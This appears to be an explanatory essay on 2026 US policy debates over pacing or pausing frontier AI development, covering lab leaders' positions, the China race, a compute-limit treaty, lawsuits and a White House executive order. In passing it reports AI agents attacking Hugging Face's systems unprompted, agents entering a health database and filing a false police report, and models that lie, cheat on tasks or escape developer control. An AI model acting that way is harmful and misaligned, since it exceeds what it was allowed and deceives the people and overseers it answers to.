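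Amodei also wrote in the essay that federal rules should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The supporters of preemption in 2025, by contrast, wanted to stop states from regulating AI without setting any federal safety rules.

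Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and fears it more than Amodei does, agreed with him on both points but disagreed with the strategy behind the essay. Amodei calls it a "race to the top": Anthropic adopts safer practices, and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that the strategy works better for a leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to influence how others behave, which makes them race too, and that even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, the example a company sets does not justify building stronger models.

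### Would Amodei support a freeze?

Amodei returned to the subject in a post on X late on December 6. *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries the Reuters account. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes the condition as a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

| Date in 2026 | On halting development | On China |
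|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress | Slow down only within the American lead; seek coordination and verify it |
| November 30 | Stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" | Seek coordination on safety, but keep export controls |
| December 6 | No unilateral pause; support for a verifiable global one | Odds of China joining are "very low", "but we should try" |

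Amodei opposed a unilateral freeze throughout. The September and December statements are also compatible, since campaigning for pacing doesn't rule out accepting a freeze if China would join. Even the word "infeasible" is consistent with "very low" odds.

The word "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the December post. In November Amodei gave three grounds for rejecting a halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely. A verified freeze that included China would largely remove his worry about authoritarian states. It would still postpone the benefits, and would be unnecessary if developers could make AI safe without it. So either the November sentence was about a halt without China, or by December he thought the time gained was worth postponing the benefits. He said in December that a global pause could give researchers at least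 an extra year or two for safety, the same amount of time he had hoped in September to gain from pacing. The change is therefore fairly small, and it affects his view of an agreement he does not expect to happen.

Amodei also wrote in the November essay that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise doesn't depend on what China or OpenAI does. It covers only Anthropic, so it is consistent with his opposition to a unilateral national freeze, but it does mean he doesn't consider the race with China reason enough to continue whatever the danger. He accepts the race argument because he thinks careful development is safe enough. Many safety advocates disagree that it is safe enough, and so reject the argument.

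Taken together, the three statements make a freeze depend on China taking part and on other countries being able to confirm that it had stopped. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, which suggests that a reliable freeze would require outside evaluators in Chinese labs as well as American ones. He would also keep export controls, which Beijing wants removed. Those controls may give American negotiators something to trade, but they also give China a reason to suspect that the aim is to hold it back.

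White reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the September essay by accusing American organizations of "fearmongering", and that China had no plans to slow its AI development. Some Chinese researchers distrust Anthropic in particular. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his skill at writing specialized code within six months to a year. But he thought that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also said he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu is one engineer and does not set policy, but he reasons about rivals much as American labs do.

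Amodei thought it more realistic than a freeze that democracies would constrain China with security measures and export controls, while China limited its own AI because of the threat it posed to the Communist Party. There is a little evidence that China might limit itself. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, said in September that AI could threaten the party. Noah Smith argued that month that China needed to be made "properly scared" of AI. But a frightened Beijing could control how people use AI without slowing the training of stronger models, in which case Chinese labs would not fall behind and American labs would gain no extra time.

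### What the other labs accepted

Several companies praised the September plan, but they did not all commit themselves to the same parts of it.

| Leader | What he supported | What he withheld or left vague |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slower progress; embedded evaluators at OpenAI | How much slower to go |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The plan's general direction | Parts of it that he thought needed reassessment |
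| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | The call to slow down | What his own companies would do |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Independent safety evaluators | A slowdown; he wanted to accelerate AI's benefits |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company's freedom to pause over safety | Any coordinated slowdown |

Altman made the most concrete promise. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, White reports. Around the same time, he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)).

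On November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. He would raise them as safety measures improved and human capabilities grew. Landymore reports that in the same statement Altman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

In a podcast released on December 6, Altman also called for limits on "how fast and how far" recursive self-improvement "is allowed to go", because he was not very confident that labs could start the full process without anything going wrong for people. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Tom Sanders, 2026) describes the limit on intelligence as one that governments would impose. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes common limits on self-improvement that the labs would agree on among themselves.

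A limit on intelligence raises a harder problem with China than Amodei's waiting period does. If the limit applied only to American companies, Chinese labs would eventually pass it. If it applied to both countries, Chinese labs could catch up to American ones. Hawks would dislike either result. It is also unclear how to measure a model's intelligence relative to people's, since models already outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy.

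Hassabis said that the direction was "correct for meeting this critical moment". Musk endorsed the plan, but days later Fortune reported that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. The expansion shows how little an endorsement committed a company to do, but it does not prove that Musk was insincere, because a company can build data centers and still improve its models more slowly. The White House Accord, signed later that month, contained voluntary steps similar to embedded evaluators.

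Nadella supported independent evaluators but had a reservation about who benefits. He thought companies also needed to spread AI across countries, communities and businesses, and that a handful of organizations must not control it. A slowdown among a few leading labs could work against that aim if it kept newcomers from catching up.

Zuckerberg openly declined to join. He said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He thought market forces would be enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places him closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg accepted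 that a company might pause its own development over safety concerns, but expected demand for safe products to push it to do so. His chief scientist had signed the July letter, which called for tools to pace AI but did not commit anyone to using them.

Customers have reason to avoid a model that leaks their data or ruins their files, but much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as an attack by escaped agents on other people's computers. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore weakest for the kind of danger that worried Amodei in the Hugging Face incident.

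Meta's refusal mattered more after October, when its Muse models reached the frontier. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued from game theory that a coordinated effort fails if one party does not comply. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down and Meta does not, Meta can take their customers, which gives both companies a reason to speed up again. This is the race argument with Meta in place of China. Congress cannot bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, but it could solve the problem within the United States by passing a law that binds every company, which is one reason Amodei moved from voluntary steps in September to proposed legislation in November.

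Some critics agreed that AI was moving too fast but objected to the labs' role. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asked whether the industry should police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The charge of regulatory capture rests on the suspicion that a leading company may benefit if everyone slows down together. The November essay called for outside audits and a law, which answered part of Karpf's objection, but Amodei still drafted the principles himself.

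### Slowing down as a gift to China

Leavy (2026) made the hawkish objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published four days after the September essay. He argued that a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatened both.

Leavy argued that China was already ahead in open-weight models. People had downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, three billion times in six months, and developing countries were quickly adopting Chinese AI. Amodei wanted inspectors inside labs, tests before release, and an owner who could withdraw a model if something went wrong. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded and changed it, so Leavy expected Amodei's plan to cripple American open-weight models and leave the field to China.

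This objection raises a problem that the usual measure of the lead leaves out. A Chinese model can be months behind the best American one and still become the standard in Indonesia or Kenya because it is free. But the problem comes mostly from safety rules for releasing models and would exist at any speed of development. A company that publishes its weights could still admit evaluators and test a model before release. Only the ability to recall a model is incompatible with open weights, and a law could require that ability only for the most dangerous models and let others be open. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell most of their strongest models as closed services, so slowing the development of those models would not directly reduce the number of American models that people can download.

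Leavy's claim about superintelligence depends on how much American labs slow down. If they delay by less than their lead, they still arrive first, but nobody knows the lead precisely. If American labs assumed an eight-month lead and delayed by six months, but the true lead was three, they would finish three months behind. Amodei's rule therefore needs a safety margin, and with a three-month lead, that margin would leave almost no time for a slowdown.

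Amodei replied that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China. In November he endorsed all three chip bills then before Congress. He also argued that worries about China had to be weighed against the need to make AI safe, according to Mowshowitz, who agreed with all of this.

The reply about advantage is convincing for the measures Amodei has specified. A 90-day wait might shorten the lead by a few weeks, and embedded evaluators would shorten it by even less. The reply is not convincing for a slowdown of an extra year or two, which is longer than the whole lead. Opponents who call the plan a gift to China usually attack the longer slowdown, while supporters usually defend the modest measures, so both can be right about the version they mean.

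### The case that a Chinese lead would be dangerous

Bauschard criticized the China clause from the opposite direction. He complained that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it, mentioning China "as though the word itself completes the impact analysis". He argued that a particular advantage matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other.

Bauschard proposed judging one country's AI advantage by asking whether it is offensive or defensive, whether it works reliably outside a benchmark, whether the other country can counter it, whether its owner can use it at scale, and whether it will last beyond the next model release. He would call it a serious danger if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from, but not if China only ranked higher on a general leaderboard.

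As Bauschard quotes him, Amodei argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoided the risks, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones controlled by AI. The first point partly answers Bauschard's charge that Amodei forgets about loss of control when he discusses China, because Amodei counts the possibility that Chinese AI might escape control as part of the danger.

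Amodei's contrast between careful American companies and Chinese labs is hard to accept, because his essay is about an accident at OpenAI and he also admits to similar incidents at Anthropic. Chinese labs may well be less careful, but he needs evidence about their practices to show it. The military branch of his argument fails several of Bauschard's questions as it stands, since a fleet of drones requires factories as well as a good model. His argument would be stronger if he used cyberattacks, the subject of Anthropic's Mythos example.

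The two branches also lead to different policies. If the main danger is that a Chinese lab will lose control of its AI, the United States would gain from sharing safety methods and incident reports with China. Amodei praised the White House in November for setting up an incident-reporting hotline with Beijing. If the main danger is that China will keep control and use AI for conquest, some of that help could increase the danger, because a technique that makes a model reliably follow its owner's instructions would also make it a better weapon.

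## Safety advocates and their allies on the left and right

Safety advocates were asking for more than pacing long before Amodei proposed it. In 2023 they wanted a six-month pause, and by late 2025 they wanted an indefinite ban on superintelligence. In that time they gained allies among Trump's populist supporters, progressives, unions and churches, many of whom distrusted AI companies for other reasons. The advocates still disagree about how to answer the race argument, especially about whether the United States should stop before China does.

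### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include "all key actors", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The letter did not mention China. No lab paused, and Musk founded xAI the same year.

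The signatories hoped that labs would use the six months to write shared safety rules, but nobody could know whether the rules would be ready in time. The institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence replaced the time limit with conditions. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

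The ban could last for decades, but it would leave developers free to improve AI that falls short of superintelligence. That made it easier for people outside the AI field to sign. The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Statement listed national security among its concerns, but Mullen's signature alone is little evidence of what serving officers think.

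The coalition became more organized in January 2026, when about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that attendees didn't know who else was coming until they walked in, because the organizers had kept the guest list secret. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute released in March. Bannon signed it alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

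AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration has 34 principles. Its five themes are human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, protection of human experience, personal freedom and agency, and corporate accountability. Several of them concern products that companies already sell. A freeze on training would leave those products on the market, so someone could support most of the declaration without wanting a freeze, or want a freeze but consider that insufficient.

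On September 15, 2026, three days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) had reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, would join them. The aim was to get Congress to act faster, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026). Both men called for stronger oversight, and the next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

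### What the allies fear

Roll Call reports that Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, as well as damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. He thinks it is irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced if their leaders admit they are losing control. Safety advocates make a similar argument.

Unions worry more about jobs. In March 2026 the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, brought labor leaders and members of Congress together to plan a response to AI that threatens to displace workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026). Even a model that researchers had shown to be controllable could displace workers, so a union might keep opposing it when a safety advocate would have less reason to.

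Many religious conservatives fear concentrated power. A commentary in The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, warned of AI controlled by Silicon Valley's new "robber barons" or by a centralized government like Beijing's surveillance state. It presented China as an example of what the United States could become. Readers who share that fear would see an American company or government using AI to dominate Americans as little better than a Chinese victory, so they would find the argument for racing China much less persuasive.

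The populist right has mostly asked for oversight. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter from the group Humans First asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. Companies could keep training under that plan, so it is not a freeze.

The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* examines the campaign's links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. It also quotes critics who think Republican lobbyists have been hired for "cover" while the staff, donors and agenda remain overwhelmingly Democratic. The funding is a fair reason to doubt that Humans First began among Trump's voters, but the campaign had an existing audience among Republicans, 54% of whom said in the September AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast.

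### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues consider even that unacceptable. They think the danger is greater because training produces a model made of hundreds of billions of numbers. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what the model will do, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, and the institute expects stronger models to be harder to correct.

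The institute therefore wants to halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers solve these problems, which could take decades. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both paused, a developer in a third country might catch up in a couple of years. The institute concludes that the two governments should lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country, with access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining and sanctions as a last resort.

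The treaty would limit how much computation developers could use to train a model:

| Computing operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Coalition approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is one hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act's duties would begin. It is also below the institute's estimate of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

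Inspectors would enforce the limits by watching chips. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The time a hidden group of chips needs is:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

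If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, someone cheating with 16 chips could train a model that requires approval (10²² operations) in about a week, but would need about two years to train a prohibited one (10²⁴ operations).

The treaty answers the race argument by making China stop too. Its weakest assumption is that counting chips will remain enough, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a run at the legal limit would achieve what now takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The coalition could lower the limit, but would then have to watch many more chips. The institute would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence, but inspectors cannot count ideas as they count chips. The institute admits that advances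 in AI could make the treaty less effective.

Hawks would object that the treaty gives up the American lead, and the institute concedes that it does. America's much larger supply of chips, for example, would be worth far less if neither country could do large training runs. That might make the treaty more attractive to Beijing than a freeze that kept China in second place. The institute also admits that the treaty could leak sensitive information, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian power, but it thinks racing to superintelligence is worse.

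Someone who accepts that comparison can still object that neither government is close to agreeing. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem. In September 2026 the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026), but Trump soon rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). An alert system would also be less intrusive than the treaty, which would put inspectors in data centers rather than let each government decide what to reveal. The institute accepts that the political will does not yet exist and proposes to build up to the full treaty in stages. That makes the plan useful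 preparation for a crisis that changes both governments' minds, but it doesn't cover what the United States should do if China keeps refusing.

### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, has an answer for that case. The day after Amodei's November essay, Lifland (2026) set out the project's two main disagreements with him in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

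The first is about how much time safety work needs. Lifland thinks Amodei's essay implies that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk "very small", though he grants Amodei does not say so explicitly. The project thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. If "many years" means only three and Chinese labs keep their pace, an American lead of three to eight months would run out at least 28 months too early. The project therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

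The second disagreement is about stopping AI development, which Amodei rejected in his essay. The project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. Lifland gives two models for this deal, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty. The United States would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

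Amodei moved closer to the project's position in his December 6 post, where he said he would support a verifiable global pause. Their main remaining disagreement is about who stops first, since the project would accept a unilateral freeze as a first step and Amodei would not.

Halting American labs could persuade Beijing because the United States would be giving up something valuable, whereas Beijing could dismiss an offer to stop someday as a trick to slow China down. But the American lead would shrink while the labs were halted for talks. If China kept its pace and the talks took six months, an eight-month lead would shrink to two months, and a three-month lead would become a three-month deficit. Chinese negotiators could gain ground by prolonging the talks, and if the talks failed, the United States would have little or no lead left to let it go slowly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's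 view that China negotiates only because America is ahead suggests the same danger.

A public deadline would reduce the incentive to stall, and the United States would lose less ground during the pause if Chinese labs depend heavily on copying new American models. But the plan still assumes that American restraint will make an agreement with Beijing more likely, rather than encourage China to catch up. There is little evidence either way, because the United States has never tried it. The assumption is safer to rely on for a pause of a month or two than for one of six months.

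The project also estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to top-level AI researchers | Delay to AI for nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait before a new model helps build the next | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

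These are the middle values of wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions that Lifland describes as generous.

The project's most surprising estimate is that Anthropic's decision to postpone its next big training run by six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research goes on in the meantime. The project suspects this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait is shorter but would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it to successive models.

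Judging by these estimates, the 60–90-day wait might also use up more of the American lead than its length implies. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a delay of 3.5 months would eliminate the lead under the shortest estimate. The project still wants a longer wait, which is consistent with its view that safety depends on an agreement with China.

Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. But to slow development, he prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking models whose abilities exceed their safeguards. He also thinks disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is still immature.

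### Rules too light to lose a race

Other advocates answer that the safety rules Congress and the states are considering would barely slow anyone. They can cite Astral Codex Ten's estimate that the rules would add 1% or 2% to training costs, compared with America's tenfold advantage over China in computing power. This argument requires neither trust in Beijing nor a treaty, so it is the easiest of the answers to defend to a China hawk.

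It depends on the rules staying light. The essay guessed that the next round of rules, with outside safety audits and location checks for chips, might add another 1%, but admitted not knowing the details. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that such rules would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centers. Auditing would probably cost little compared with a frontier lab's budget, but the reader is right that location checks would affect every buyer of the chips.

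Another reader raised a more serious problem with a common proposal from safety advocates, which is to limit new training runs to the computing power used for the last generation of models. The cost of that limit would grow as companies bought more chips they could not fully use. The limit would also stop American training runs from growing while Chinese ones caught up. Astral Codex Ten treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as a lead of one to two years, so China could match the largest American runs in about that time.

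A third reader noted a fair limit on the argument, saying that a country can sensibly adopt "light" rules alone but that "heavy" ones, such as ending work on stronger models, make little sense without an international agreement.

Safety advocates have their own reason to find the argument unsatisfying. If the AI Futures Project is right that safety needs many years, rules that hardly slow development will not provide enough time. The rules might still catch a dangerous model before release or reveal an accident that would otherwise stay secret, and that chance is worth a 2% cost even to someone who thinks much more is necessary.

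### A deal with China, but not a ban

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, takes a position between favoring light rules and seeking a treaty to stop superintelligence. On September 2, 2026, its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, urged Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to "end the reckless competition". Three weeks later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. Steinhauser praised them for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

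An enforceable deal with China could set common safety tests, or limits on AI that improves itself, without freezing training. A group that wants such a deal can work with politicians who would never vote for a ban. But it must eventually say what the deal would forbid, because inspectors can't verify an end to "reckless competition" unless both governments agree on what counts as reckless.

On November 12, the Alliance went further and joined the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and two other nonprofits in a lawsuit asking a California court to halt frontier AI development.

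### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

The suit names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs want the San Francisco Superior Court to impose a freeze that would bar these companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research on more capable AI by themselves, which would limit recursive self-improvement.

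California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms public health or interferes with people's use of their property, which here includes computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

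- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing superintelligence, or AI that matches people generally
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the groups' claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. They probably make this claim because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property.

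Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that other AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then cites the companies' own warnings. Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

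The executives' statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are weaker evidence that a court should stop all development. Hacking another company's computers is already illegal, but no law clearly prohibits building AI as capable as people. A judge could accept the claims about hacking and order better containment without ordering a freeze. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI under the same law, gives a judge grounds for that narrower view. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI.

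Suing before a catastrophe happens is difficult, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can do it. The plaintiffs partly answer these doubts by alleging harm that has already occurred as well as worse harm to come. By November 13, no court had ruled on the case and no company had filed a response.

The suit's grounds for a halt do not address the argument about a race with China. The complaint opens with accidents and warnings, and none of the five practices depends on what China does. China could still come up in court, because California judges weigh an activity's social value against its harm when deciding whether it is a public nuisance. The companies could argue that staying ahead of China has great social value. An order would be a unilateral and incomplete freeze, since it would bind only five American developers and leave Chinese developers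 and other American companies free to continue.

The suit would have America stop first, which is hard to reconcile with the Alliance's call for a deal between Trump and Xi. The AI Futures Project also wants America to stop first, but as a signal from the government before negotiations. Beijing would learn little about the president's intentions from a court order, and he could not promise to keep the order in force as part of a bargain. The Alliance may simply see the suit as a way to pressure companies and Congress. Steinhauser defended it by pointing to executives who admit they "cannot reliably control" their technology. That is a reason to act, but it doesn't explain what to do about China.

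Legal pressure may already have had an effect. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing does not prove that Florida's request caused the pause. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models unless it could ensure they were aligned with human values.

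AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If the suit succeeds, American labs will find it much harder to coordinate voluntarily, and supporters of a slowdown will have to rely more on Congress.

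## The White House: no slowdown, a voluntary accord and talks with Xi

The campaigns and lawsuits sought a halt that President Donald Trump had already refused. In September 2026, he said repeatedly that the United States would not slow down on AI, and he dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a hoax. His administration's actions were more mixed. In June it had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. In September it agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump got six companies to sign promises about safety.

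### Why Trump refused a slowdown

Trump had favored light regulation since returning to office in January 2025. He soon revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight, and his AI Action Plan followed six months later. When Amodei called for slower progress on September 12, 2026, Trump rejected the idea within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On September 14 he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and said on the live call that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". He also posted that day that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, *Fortune*, 2026).

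The hoax argument and the China argument are separate. If the danger is a hoax, a freeze is unnecessary whatever China does. The race with China matters only to someone who thinks the danger may be real and has to decide whether to accept it. Trump combined the two arguments on September 26, when he told reporters that people who wanted brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to Al Jazeera's report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

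Trump gave little evidence that the danger was invented. He compared the warnings to those about global warming and to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia, which he also calls hoaxes. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face without being asked to, although the attack does not show that AI will take over the world.

Trump's description of the lead also weakens his argument about the race. If the United States is far ahead, it can give up some of its lead to work on safety, as Amodei proposed. Even a short slowdown is risky if the lead is only three months, but then Trump is wrong about its size. He could answer, as some hawks do, that he would give up none of the lead, however long.

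At the United Nations, Trump spoke against global control of AI. That September, in his last address to the General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to adopt guardrails. Two-thirds of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but he showed no sign of reconsidering.

### The June order on early access

Trump's main act on frontier models before the September dispute was Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He worried that the policy could reduce America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order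 that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The administration had considered giving itself 90 days to review a model, but the final order allows 30 (Mondaq, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*).

The full text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

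1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if so, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

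News reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release. The order counts them from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public one, so the review need not delay the public release. A developer can also keep training its next model in the meantime. Even someone who fully accepts the argument about China therefore has little reason to object to the order.

The review's test covers cyber abilities, but not biological weapons or whether a model will do what its developers intend. A model that is poor at hacking could therefore pass and still be hard to control.

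The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security* quotes a social media post in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all and said "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. But the lawyers writing for Mondaq thought taking part could be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out might face national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

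### How the government withdrew two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1, after 19 days. Garekar reports that the administration feared people could get around the models' cybersecurity guardrails. She explains that the administration had to rely on export law because the United States has no law specifically about AI safety.

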